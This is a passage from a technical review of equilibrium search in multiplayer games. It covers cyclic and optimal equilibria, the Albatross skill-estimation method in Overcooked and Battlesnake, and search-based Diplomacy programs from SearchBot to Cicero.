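
Repeated backups don't converge in this example. In a search from state 1 that gives every leaf a value of 0, player 1's recommended move is to keep at depth 1, send at depths 2 and 3, keep at depths 4 to 6, and send at depths 7 and 8. The pattern repeats every five depths. Each recommendation is correct for a game that ends after that many moves.

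Zinkevich and colleagues propose using the whole cycle as the solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players rotate through a fixed list of strategies, and nobody gains by deviating at any point. In random games with simultaneous moves, one correlated-equilibrium rule found such a cycle about 99% of the time. In 26% of the largest games, which had three actions per player, none of the methods they tried converged to a fixed policy.

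### Passing up every equilibrium

In a finite tree, solving each node exactly produces an equilibrium, but it may be a poor one. *An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-player Game Trees* (Littman, Ravi et al., 2006) gives an exact method for finding the best equilibrium when two players take turns with perfect information. The method passes the set of all equilibrium payoffs from each node to its parent, instead of choosing one payoff at each node.

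In one example, player 2 moves first and can end the game with payoffs of 1,000 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. Otherwise, player 1 chooses between (2, 3) and (2, 100). Player 1 gets 2 either way, so a search designed to find a high total payoff might break the tie in favour of (2, 100). Player 2 then lets player 1 choose, and the total is 102. If player 1 would choose (2, 3) instead, player 2 ends the game to get 4 rather than 3, and the total is 1,004.

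The method combines the sets from two children in three steps:

1. Keep a payoff pair from one child if it gives the player who is choosing at least as much as their worst equilibrium payoff in the other child. The threat of that worst outcome can deter the player from switching.
2. If a pair from each child gives that player the same payoff, add every mixture of the two pairs.
3. Pass the combined set up to the parent.

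In the example, player 1's node passes every pair from (2, 3) to (2, 100) up the tree. At the root, the method keeps those that give player 2 at least 4, along with (1000, 4) and the mixtures between (2, 4) and (1000, 4). It then selects the best pair from this set and works back down the tree to find the strategies that produce it.

Randomising can raise the players' total payoff even though they can see everything. In another example, the equilibria without randomisation have payoffs of (3, 1) and (3, 3), but randomising at two nodes gives (5, 2).

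Littman and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 deals of a two-player card game with all cards visible. With five cards each, 52% of deals had more than one equilibrium. A search that kept an arbitrary equilibrium at each node took about 2 seconds per deal, compared with 11 seconds for the exact method, but missed the highest total payoff in 41.5% of deals. In 11.8% of deals, reaching the highest total required players to randomise.

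The running time grows at most with the cube of the number of leaves. With chance events, finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It is also NP-hard for a single table of simultaneous moves. Littman and colleagues left open whether an efficient method exists for three or more players.

### Backing up a coarse correlated equilibrium

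A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to approximate. In this equilibrium, players decide whether to follow the referee before hearing their recommendations, and no player gains by committing to a fixed action instead. If all players learn with vanishing regret, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of these equilibria, even in general-sum games with many players.

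Yu and colleagues used this idea in NN-CCE, an early test of one equilibrium method on both cooperative and competitive tasks. The program generates sample games and works backwards from their last time step. At each sampled state, the players repeatedly choose actions with a variant of EXP3, while a neural network estimates the value of each joint action. The players' average payoffs become the state's values, and another network learns to predict these values for use at the previous time step. The program then trains a policy network for each player, which chooses moves during play without further search.

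The table gives NN-CCE's win rates. PSRO builds up a collection of best responses, and CFR is based on regret. MADDPG is a widely used learning method for several players.

| Tasks | Opponent | NN-CCE's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-card Goofspiel | PSRO | 70% |
| Six-card Goofspiel | CFR | 91% |
| Three games with moving particles | MADDPG | 81–85% |
| Three football scenarios | MADDPG | 60–63% |
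| Three StarCraft battles | MADDPG | 60–64% |
| The same nine particle, football and StarCraft tasks | Monte Carlo tree search for simultaneous moves | 83–100% |

Yu and colleagues also compared NN-CCE with MAPPO, a learning method for cooperative teams, in six football scenarios. NN-CCE had a higher success rate in four, by 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points, and a slightly lower one in the other two. The MAPPO results came from an earlier paper, and MAPPO had trained against a fixed opponent, whereas NN-CCE trained against itself.

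The tests show that one method can handle both kinds of task, but not how much the backup contributed, because Yu and colleagues did not try a different backup in the same program. The Goofspiel result against CFR is also weak evidence. An equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game does at least as well as any opponent on average, so CFR's loss of 91% of games suggests that it was far from converging.

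The values can also assume more coordination than the players can achieve. The two cooks' meeting is worth 1 if a referee tosses one coin to decide which way they pass each other, but 0.5 if each chooses a side at random. NN-CCE's policy networks sample actions independently, so they cannot coordinate their random choices as the referee does. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents teammates from coordinating a random strategy against an opponent, but consider it less important in cooperative tasks, where a single good joint action is enough.

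Equilibrium selection also remains a problem. The climbing game has equilibria worth 7 and 11, which contradicts Yu and colleagues' claim that an equilibrium cannot exist alongside a strictly better one. They recognise that separately trained players may follow different equilibria. Removing dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative, raised NN-CCE's average score against MADDPG from 15.3 to 18.8 in a small test. But this cannot decide between the climbing game's two pure equilibria, because each uses actions that are best responses to each other.

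## Can the search allow for players who make mistakes?

A search can allow for mistakes by predicting the other players' moves with a model of imperfect play, instead of assuming they play as well as it does. Albatross, a program by Mahlau and colleagues, describes each player's skill with one number, the precision λ of their smooth best response. It learns in advance how to play alongside or against players with any λ, then estimates each player's λ from their moves during the game. This worked well against weak Battlesnake programs and with a simulated human partner in the cooking game Overcooked. Mahlau and colleagues did not test it with real people, whose mistakes often follow patterns that a single number can't describe.

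### Two networks

Albatross first trains a network called the proxy model to play like players of different skill. It needs no human data. Each training game works as follows:

1. Draw a λ between 0, which is random play, and 10, which is close to optimal play. All players use this λ for the whole game.
2. At each move, search to a fixed depth and solve every node for a logit equilibrium at that λ, using 150 rounds of stochastic fictitious play.
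3. Train the network to predict the strategy and value at the root from the current state and λ.

Mahlau and colleagues draw values near 0 and 10 more often, because neural networks tend to be less accurate at the edges of their input range. On a 5 × 5 Battlesnake board, which is small enough to solve exactly, this sampling gave smaller errors than uniform sampling for most values of λ.

A second network, the response model, learns how to play with the players that the proxy model imitates. Its inputs are the state and a separate λ for each other player. The proxy model supplies the other players' strategies at each node of the search, so there is no equilibrium to solve. The search calculates the expected payoff of each of the response model's actions, applies a softmax with a precision of 10, and passes the resulting expected payoff up the tree.

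An exact best response would earn slightly more against the proxy model, but it is a less stable training target, as is an exact equilibrium. In one Overcooked kitchen, the softmax best response scored slightly higher than the exact best response and varied less between training runs.

In the tests, Albatross did no searching and chose its moves directly from the response network.

### What the weak player knows

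Mahlau and colleagues call the resulting set of strategies a smooth best response logit equilibrium. The weak players behave as if everyone's precision were as low as their own, and the strong player responds to that behaviour. The weak players do not respond to the strong player's actual strategy, so this is not an equilibrium in the usual sense.

A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium instead assumes that the strong player commits to a strategy, and that the weak player observes it and makes a smooth best response. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, argue that this suits repeated contests, because an opponent can learn a strategy by watching it. Mahlau and colleagues object that a weak player can't know the strong player's strategy when they first meet.

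The earlier table with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 1) shows how much the assumption matters. If the column player has a precision of 1, they choose column 1 with probability 0.311 at the logit equilibrium. The table below gives the row player's expected payoff when the column player keeps to that strategy, and when the column player observes the row player's probabilities and responds to them.

| Row player's strategy | Probability of row 1 | Column player keeps to the logit strategy | Column player observes and responds |
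|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Quantal Stackelberg | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Softmax response, precision 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Exact best response | 0 | 0.38 | −0.76 |

The exact best response earns the most from an opponent who doesn't adapt, but loses badly to one who does, even though that opponent is still weak. The softmax response that Albatross uses is less risky, but it still does much worse than the Nash strategy if the opponent adapts.

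Milec and colleagues proved that computing the best commitment, a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, is NP-hard in sequential games with hidden information, even zero-sum ones. The best commitment can also include an action that is worse than an alternative whatever the opponent does, because committing to that action changes the opponent's response.

They used seven-card Goofspiel, the bidding game from earlier sections, to measure how much more exploitable a strategy becomes when it exploits weak opponents. Against a weak opponent, a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium scored 1.19 more than the game's value, and its exploitability was 0.115. Their best method for large games, which trains against a mixture of weak and perfect opponents, scored 2.41 more than the game's value, but its exploitability was 3.85, over 30 times as high.

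### Estimating λ from play

Albatross estimates λ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the player's observed moves most probable. Suppose the player has made K moves. Let a_k be the action chosen at move k, and u_k(a) the expected payoff of action a at that point. The logarithm of the probability of all K moves is

l(λ) = Σ_k [ λu_k(a_k) − log Σ_a e^(λu_k(a)) ].

Its slope is

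l′(λ) = Σ_k [ u_k(a_k) − Σ_a P_λ(a)u_k(a) ],

where P_λ(a) is the softmax probability of action a. The slope is zero when the player's actions are worth exactly as much in total as a softmax player with that λ would expect to earn. Because l is concave, the program can find the maximum by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If the slope at the midpoint is positive, the best λ lies in the upper half, and otherwise it lies in the lower half.

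For example, suppose a player chooses ten times between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and picks the better one eight times. The best estimate of λ is the value that gives the better action a softmax probability of 0.8, which is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

| Better action chosen | Estimated λ |
|---|---|
| 5 times out of 10 | 0 |
| 7 times | 0.85 |
| 8 times | 1.39 |
| 9 times | 2.20 |
| 10 times | No finite maximum, so the program uses 10 |

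The estimate depends on the size of the mistakes as well as their number. If the two actions differed by only 0.1, eight good choices out of ten would give an estimate of 13.9, which is above the maximum.

The payoffs u_k also depend on what everyone else is expected to do. Albatross assumes that the others follow the proxy model's strategy at λ = 10, so it measures skill relative to the equilibrium that the proxy model happened to learn. A competent player who follows a different equilibrium can look incompetent. Mahlau and colleagues give this common-payoff table as an illustration:

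| | Partner's action 1 | Partner's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own action 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Own action 2 | 1 | 2 |

A partner who always chooses action 2 is following one of the game's two pure equilibria. But if the program expects the equilibrium worth 4, it treats each of these choices as a mistake, and the estimate falls to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, the program predicts that the partner will choose at random. Against a random partner, the program's own action 1 would average 2 and action 2 would average 1.5, so it keeps choosing action 1 and both players receive 0 every round.

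### Overcooked with a simulated human

In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Both receive 20 points per soup. Researchers usually test programs in five small kitchens, each requiring a different kind of coordination. In Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks share a single loop of floor and must move around it in the same direction.

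Mahlau and colleagues paired Albatross with a behaviour-cloned partner, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. They compared Albatross with six other training methods over games of 400 time steps. The strongest earlier method was PECAN (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which trains with random mixtures of partners and sorts each new partner into one of three skill levels based on their previous games together. Albatross rates skill on a continuous scale and needs only the current game to do so.

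Albatross scored 37.6% more than PECAN on average and had the highest score in four of the five kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks. One cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving area, so neither can make soup alone. The training method has trouble there because a nearly random partner rarely passes anything useful over the counter, which leaves the response model with few rewards to learn from.

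The estimate of λ changes what Albatross does. In a kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, the partner is sometimes closer to the serving area when a soup is ready. If the estimate is high, Albatross leaves the delivery to the partner and fetches an onion for the next soup. If the estimate is low, it fetches a dish and delivers the soup itself.

To measure how a wrong estimate affects the score, Mahlau and colleagues fixed the λ that Albatross received while it played with the behaviour-cloned partner. Small errors made little difference, but a large overestimate reduced the score considerably. Overestimating a partner can leave essential jobs undone, while underestimating it mostly leads to duplicated work. The exception was again Forced Coordination, where Albatross did better with high estimates, even wrong ones, because its training at low λ had been so poor.

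The 37.6% figure depends on an imperfect imitation of human play. "Do nothing" makes up 58% of the actions in the human data, possibly because the recorded game ran too fast for people to react. A network that copies these data spends most of its time standing still. Mahlau and colleagues therefore removed the "do nothing" action and made a cook move at random after being stuck for more than three steps, as Lou and colleagues had done. Using the same corrections makes the comparison with PECAN fairer, but the partner is no longer a faithful copy of the people in the data.

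### Partners with fixed habits

Mahlau and colleagues also tested Albatross with partners that follow a script regardless of the reward, such as putting dishes all over the kitchen. Albatross had never trained with this kind of partner. The strongest competitor was Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which trains with partners who have unusual preferences. The table gives average scores, and the last column shows the best result among HSP and three other methods.

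| Kitchen | Partner's habit | Albatross | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 342.5 | 376.8 (HSP) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots and delivers soup | 309.2 | 300.1 (HSP) |
| Coordination Ring | Puts onions everywhere | 143.9 | 124.0 (maximum-entropy population) |
| Coordination Ring | Puts dishes everywhere | 117.4 | 115.4 (HSP) |
| Counter Circuit | Puts onions everywhere | 119.6 | 107.5 (HSP) |
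| Counter Circuit | Puts dishes everywhere | 78.9 | 78.5 (HSP) |

Albatross had the highest average in five of the six cases, but its lead clearly exceeded the variation between training runs only with the two partners who put onions everywhere. Its strategy can therefore cope with some partners who don't fit its model, although HSP did better with the partner who only filled pots.

### Battlesnake against weak and strong opponents

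In Battlesnake, Mahlau and colleagues compared Albatross with the version of AlphaZero that had done best in their comparison of backups, which used logit backup at λ = 10. Both had the same hardware and total training time, so each of Albatross's two networks trained for half as long as AlphaZero. Both played against the search program from the backup comparison, which ran different numbers of simulations per move to vary its strength.

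Albatross did better than AlphaZero in all three versions of the game. Its lead usually shrank as the opponents got stronger, but in the two-player game with food, the lead was largest against medium-strength opponents, which used about 1,000 simulations. These opponents made moves that AlphaZero didn't predict but were still good enough to win some games.

Albatross also finished above AlphaZero in a four-player tournament that included search programs of several strengths. It estimated AlphaZero's λ at 9.99, almost the maximum, and estimated lower values for the weaker programs.

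A cooperative version of Tron tested whether the method works with several partners at once. Four snakes on an 11 × 11 board tried to keep the whole group alive as long as possible. Albatross did slightly better than AlphaZero with weak partners and about as well with strong ones. The board fills up quickly whatever the players do, so there was little room for a large difference.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

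The softmax model treats each mistake as independent of the others, but people tend to repeat theirs. Suppose a person can walk to work by three routes worth 1, 0.8 and 0, and takes the second route every day. The maximum-likelihood estimate of λ is 1.39, which gives the best route a probability of 0.50 and the person's usual route 0.38. Another year of the same choices would not change these probabilities, since no λ of 0 or more can make a worse action more likely than a better one.

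*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) explains the problem with a similar example of a walk to work, then tests a softmax model of human play on recordings of people playing Overcooked together. In all three kitchens, the model predicted the next action no better than random guessing. The model's precision was fixed, but as the walking example shows, estimating the precision doesn't let the model learn a habit.

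Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions. A policy π, which specifies what a person does in every state, has a prior probability proportional to e^(βJ(π)), where J(π) is its expected total reward and β plays the role of λ. Each observed action then makes the policies that agree with it more probable. After someone takes the second route a few times, this model predicts they will take it again. In less than three minutes of play, it predicted people's actions in Overcooked almost as well as a network trained on a large set of human games. Programs trained with this model also cooperated better with a simulated human than programs trained with the softmax model.

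### Skill depends on the position

A person's precision can also vary with the difficulty of the decision. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions from people playing 2,416 2 × 2 games. They measured each model's accuracy on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained directly on the choices.

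| Model | Accuracy on this scale |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Noisy choices and risk aversion, with the same precision in every game | 82% |
| Precision and beliefs about the other player's precision vary by game | 96% |
| Depth of reasoning also varies by game | 97% |

A single number for the precision of people's choices captures much of the difference between human play and Nash equilibrium. But people took longer and made noisier choices in games that were harder to reason about, so an estimate from easy positions is likely to be too high for hard ones. The study looked at average choices in one-shot games without feedback, so it doesn't show how much one person's precision would vary during a long game.

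*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes replacing the constant precision with a function of the state. Albatross would then have to estimate a whole function from a few dozen moves, unless it had already learned which positions people find difficult.

### Short games and large teams

With the behaviour-cloned partner in Overcooked, Albatross needed 10 to 30 time steps to reach a stable estimate of even one number. A game of Tron lasts at most 24 moves, so a similar delay may take up much of the game.

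Luck affects the estimate of λ most at the start. The player from the earlier example, who chooses between actions worth 1 and 0 and picks the better one 80% of the time, has an 11% chance of making no mistakes in their first ten moves. Albatross would then give them the maximum λ of 10. After 30 moves, the chance of a perfect record is only about 0.1%.

Mahlau and colleagues suggest starting from a prior estimate, such as one based on a player's online ranking. The example settings in the code repository *Albatross* (ymahlau) set the initial λ to 5 for every opponent.

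Albatross's search tree also grows rapidly. In Overcooked, two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions at every step, and the training search looked only one step ahead. It looked one step ahead in the four-player snake games too, and three steps ahead in the two-player ones. The method needs the rules of the game to search, so it can't be used in environments that a program can play in but not simulate.

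### Tests with real people and unfamiliar kitchens

Lou and colleagues had already tested PECAN with 15 people, who scored higher with it than with the methods before it and rated it more adaptive than the strongest earlier method. Since Albatross appeared in 2024, researchers have made the tests harder. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes a human study in kitchens with two and three cooks. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains a program with a range of suboptimal partners and reports higher scores, fewer collisions and smoother cooperation with people in the five standard kitchens.

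The most informative of these tests changes both the partner and the kitchen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a program called CECP in randomly generated kitchens with partners at different stages of training. They asked 73 people to play with CECP and five other programs in two standard kitchens. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other programs had trained in each. CECP still had the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

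CECP estimates skill without a λ. It learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires some prediction of the partner's actions. Zhang and colleagues could use the network's internal activity to estimate a partner's stage of training, and the estimates became more accurate as the game went on. With human partners, the estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people reported. CECP also adapted its behaviour to the partner's skill. In one position, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, and otherwise used it to complete a soup in another pot.

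Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026). They gave language models the rules of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game, and asked them to write a program that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The models could test each program only by pairing it with copies of itself. In some kitchens, partners have to establish a convention during play.

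Chirra and colleagues then paired programs from separate runs of the same model. Across six kitchens, the best language model's programs averaged 137 to 218 points with these unfamiliar partners, while the best earlier learning method in each kitchen averaged 6 to 112. Ordinary self-play shows how hard this is, since it scored at least 145 with copies of itself in every kitchen but never more than 40 with partners from other runs.

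These results have replaced the 37.6% improvement as the best evidence of progress in Overcooked, although neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chirra and colleagues compared their work with Albatross. Their scores also come from different tests, since CECP played with real people and the language models' Overcooked programs played only with other programs written by language models.

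## What happened when equilibrium search was tried in Diplomacy?

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. Adding equilibrium search to a program that imitated human play put it in the top 2% of players on a popular website. But a program that learned only by playing itself did poorly among programs trained on human games, apparently because it had learned different conventions. Later programs searched for equilibria close to human play and did well against people.

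### Seven players and too many orders

Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, players write an order for each of their units, then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, support another unit or carry an army across water.

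All units are equally strong, so players need support to make progress. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France and Germany each send one army to Burgundy, and neither gets in. If a second French army supports the first, France succeeds. Germany can't stop this alone, but Italy can cancel the support by attacking the second French army.

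In the full game, players negotiate privately before each turn, and their promises are not binding. Most research uses the no-press version, which has no messages. Most of the programs' scores below use a rule that gives a winner all the points and, if nobody wins, divides them in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. For example, players who finish with 17, 10 and 7 centres get 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally strong players average 14.3% each.

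The players can choose about 10²² combinations of orders on the first turn and about 10⁴⁶ on a typical later turn. No program can build a payoff table that large, so the searches below consider a small sample of orders and solve for an equilibrium only on the current turn.

### Best response policy iteration

Anthony and colleagues started with neural networks that imitated human play and improved them by repeating four steps:

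1. In each position, sample some candidate sets of orders for one player.
2. Sample B sets of orders for the other six players from the policy to respond to.
3. Estimate each candidate's value as Q(c) = (1/B) Σ_k v(s, c, b_k), where v is the value network's estimate of the position that follows if the player chooses c and the others choose b_k. Play the candidate with the highest estimate.
4. Play many games this way, then train the networks to predict the chosen orders and the results.

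Some variants of this method approximate fictitious play over the whole course of training, but none solves a turn for an equilibrium. In the variant FPPI-2, each player responds to six opponents who all use the same randomly chosen earlier version of the policy.

Sampling also makes the method resemble stochastic fictitious play. The best response depends on which candidates and opposing orders the program samples, so the network learns a mixed strategy. Anthony and colleagues tested this in Colonel Blotto, where players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. With ten coins and three fields, any fixed division loses to one that adds a coin to two fields and takes two from the third. Exact best responses to the latest strategy made no progress, but sampled responses did. In a game with six fields, fictitious play with sampled responses took one second to reach an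 accuracy that took the exact version over three hours.

They also proved a bound on average regret for stochastic fictitious play with any number of players in continuous time. The bound is log(m)/λ for m actions and precision λ, the same as Fudenberg and Levine's. In continuous time, the most that any fixed mixed strategy could have earned so far, including an entropy bonus, grows at the same rate as the player's own total of payoffs and bonuses. The two totals therefore stay within a constant of each other, and removing the bonuses changes the average by at most log(m)/λ. When the bound holds for every player, the time average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium to within that error, which is 0.039 for 50 actions and a precision of 100. The theorem assumes exact softmax responses, which the Diplomacy program doesn't use, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium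 the players approach.

In Diplomacy, a single FPPI-2 player scored 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, an earlier program that imitated people, while a single DipNet player scored 0.8% against six copies of FPPI-2. Draws were split equally among the survivors. FPPI-1, a version that did worse than FPPI-2 against other trained programs, scored 26.4% against six copies of DipNet. Beating other trained programs was therefore a poor guide to success against programs that imitate people.

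### SearchBot

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, solved for an equilibrium during play. They first trained a "blueprint" network to imitate above-average players in 46,148 online games. Their program, SearchBot, then chooses its orders as follows:

1. For each player, take the sets of orders that the blueprint considers most likely, usually five for every unit the player has. A player with three units gets 15 candidates.
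2. Estimate the payoff of a combination of orders by letting everyone follow the blueprint for two or three more movement turns, then applying a value network.
3. Run regret matching for 256 to 4,096 rounds to approximate an equilibrium of this one-turn game.
4. Draw SearchBot's orders from its strategy in the final round.

If each of the seven players has 15 candidates, a full table of their combinations would have about 171 million cells. In each round, SearchBot instead samples one choice per player and compares each player's candidates against the others' sampled choices, which takes 105 comparisons. It takes 2 to 20 minutes per move.

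SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, with an average score of 26.6% and a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of 901 players. Gray and colleagues fixed bugs and improved the program during the three months of testing, so the score covers more than one version.

Most of the improvement came from the search. Against six copies of DipNet, the blueprint scored 20.2% without search and SearchBot scored 51.1%. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention tried to find weaknesses by repeatedly playing against six copies of each program. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. All their points against SearchBot came from five games as France.

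Gray and colleagues also tested a program that played the best response to the blueprint. Against six copies of the blueprint, it scored 69.3%, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%. But it scored only 11.1% against six copies of SearchBot, while one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six copies of it. Solving for an equilibrium therefore led to lower scores against predictable opponents but higher scores against opponents that also searched.

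SearchBot was weaker in endgames. When one player was close to winning, it sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. In some of these positions, none of its candidate actions could have prevented the loss.

### DORA

SearchBot used its equilibria to choose moves, but its value network learned only from human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, which instead trains its value network on the results of an equilibrium backup one turn deep, using regret matching to approximate the equilibrium. A second network learns to suggest the orders that the equilibrium uses.

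A network trained without human data may never generate a good set of orders. In one position, Austria had over four million legal combinations, and only two could dislodge a dangerous French army. DORA searches for such orders with a version of double oracle. It takes a set of orders from the current equilibrium, changes the orders of units near a random point on the map, and repeats this to build a pool of alternatives. If the best alternative improves on the equilibrium payoff by enough, DORA adds it to the table and solves for the equilibrium again.

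This worked very well in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against five leading players and won 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck. However, it was still highly exploitable, since a program trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of games.

In the seven-player game, the results depended heavily on who else was playing. The table includes a variant of DORA that started from human games and used human-like candidate orders throughout training.

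| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA training run | 7.5% |
| Second DORA training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Variant with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Variant with a human start | 0.5% |
| Variant with a human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Variant with a human start | 2.2% |

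DORA may have scored below average against SearchBot because it was a weaker program, but that wouldn't explain why two runs of the same training method both did badly as the outsider. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs had probably reached different equilibria. A supporting order is useless unless it exactly matches the move it supports, so two allies can fail if they expect to attack different places, even if either attack would have worked.

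Equilibrium strategies are safe in two-player zero-sum games, but this safety doesn't extend to seven players, where a player who follows one equilibrium can do badly among six others who follow a different one. Regret matching also isn't guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium with seven players, so the matches are better evidence of incompatible conventions than of exact equilibria.

More self-play could make the problem worse. The variant that started from human play scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. When its candidate orders could also move away from human play, it scored 18.6% after the same 300,000 updates.

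### An equilibrium close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that penalises strategies for differing from human play. Let τ(a) be the probability that a network trained on human games gives to action a. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a strategy π is from τ:

D(π‖τ) = Σ_a π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

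It is zero when the two are the same. Each player tries to maximise their expected payoff minus D(π‖τ)/λ. Jacob and colleagues use the symbol λ for the weight of the penalty, but here it remains the precision, so the weight is 1/λ. If u(a) is the average payoff of action a against the others' play, the best strategy has almost the same form as the logit response:

| Rule | Probability of action a is proportional to | Strategy at λ = 0 |
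|---|---|---|
| Logit response | e^(λu(a)) | Uniform play |
| piKL | τ(a)e^(λu(a)) | Human play |

The two rules are identical if τ is uniform. For m actions, the divergence from uniform play is log m − H(π), so penalising it has the same effect as rewarding entropy. Replacing uniform play with human play changes what the players do when their actions have similar payoffs.

For example, suppose two allies must each choose whether to attack place A or place B. Both receive 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise, and people choose A 90% of the time. At λ = 1, the only logit equilibrium is for each to choose A or B with equal probability, so they coordinate half the time. With piKL, each chooses A with probability 0.957, and they coordinate 92% of the time.

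The human reference doesn't remove every other equilibrium. If λ is above about 5.5 in this example, the payoffs outweigh the penalty enough for the allies to settle on B instead. A program can then adopt a convention that people rarely use, particularly if it doesn't start its search from human play.

Jacob and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, in which each player's strategy is optimal against the others' joint play. In no-press Diplomacy, the algorithm predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and played better. In chess, they added ordinary tree search, which also favours the moves its network suggests, to a network trained on players rated about 1900. This raised its accuracy at predicting those players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3% and made it stronger.

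### Diplodocus and Cicero

Diplodocus, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), combined this idea with DORA's method of learning values. Its networks start from human games and then learn through self-play, with a version of piKL in place of regret matching. In a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating.

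The version of piKL in Diplodocus uses a range of precisions instead of a single one. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses the same idea to model people of different skill levels in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Albatross also represents skill with λ, but its weakest simulated players act at random, whereas a piKL player with λ = 0 behaves like a typical person in the data.

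Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, also had to negotiate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describe how it combines planning with a language model:

1. Predict every player's likely orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. Plan from these predictions, taking into account both how good each action is and how likely people are to choose it.
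3. Give the language model the orders planned for Cicero and the orders it wants from the other player, and generate a message that fits them.
4. Filter out messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.
5. Update the plan after every message, and submit the latest orders when the turn ends.

Cicero's policy and value networks learned through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league, against 82 different people according to Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY* page. It sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much search and negotiation each contributed.

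Two projects give language models a larger role. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes one to make strategic decisions in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any language model on the full game. After each round of negotiation, the software prompts the model to summarise its agreements, record whether it intends to keep them, and rate its relationship with every other player from enemy to ally.

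A program that stays close to human play can still surprise people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the Diplomacy player Markus Zijlstra recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus as Italy. Diplodocus entered one of Austria's home centres early, which players would often take as an act of war, and finished in an extremely strong position. piKL can choose such moves if they are valuable enough. If people choose an action 1% of the time, but it is worth 0.05 more than the alternatives, a piKL player with a precision of 100 will choose it 60% of the time.

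## Why can games with hidden information not be solved node by node?

When players have private information, the value of a position depends on what they would have done earlier as well as on what can happen next. A search that solves each position separately can therefore find strategies that look optimal but lose badly if the opponent changes an earlier choice. The three main fixes are to include beliefs about private information in the state, to limit what the opponent can gain by changing earlier choices, and to compute smoothed equilibria, which leave fewer solutions to choose from.

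### When every reply looks optimal

In the modified matching pennies from earlier, the matcher earns 1 for two heads, 2 for two tails and nothing otherwise. Both players should choose heads with probability 2/3, and the matcher then earns 2/3 on average. Kubicek and colleagues rewrite this as a two-move game in which the opponent places a coin and covers it, and then the matcher chooses.

To solve the matcher's decision alone, a search needs a belief about the coin. If the coin shows heads with probability b, choosing heads earns b on average and choosing tails earns 2(1 − b). Heads is better when b is above 2/3, and tails is better when b is below it. At exactly 2/3, the equilibrium belief, every reply earns the same:

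| Matcher's probability of heads | Payoff if the coin shows heads 2/3 of the time | Payoff against the worst coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

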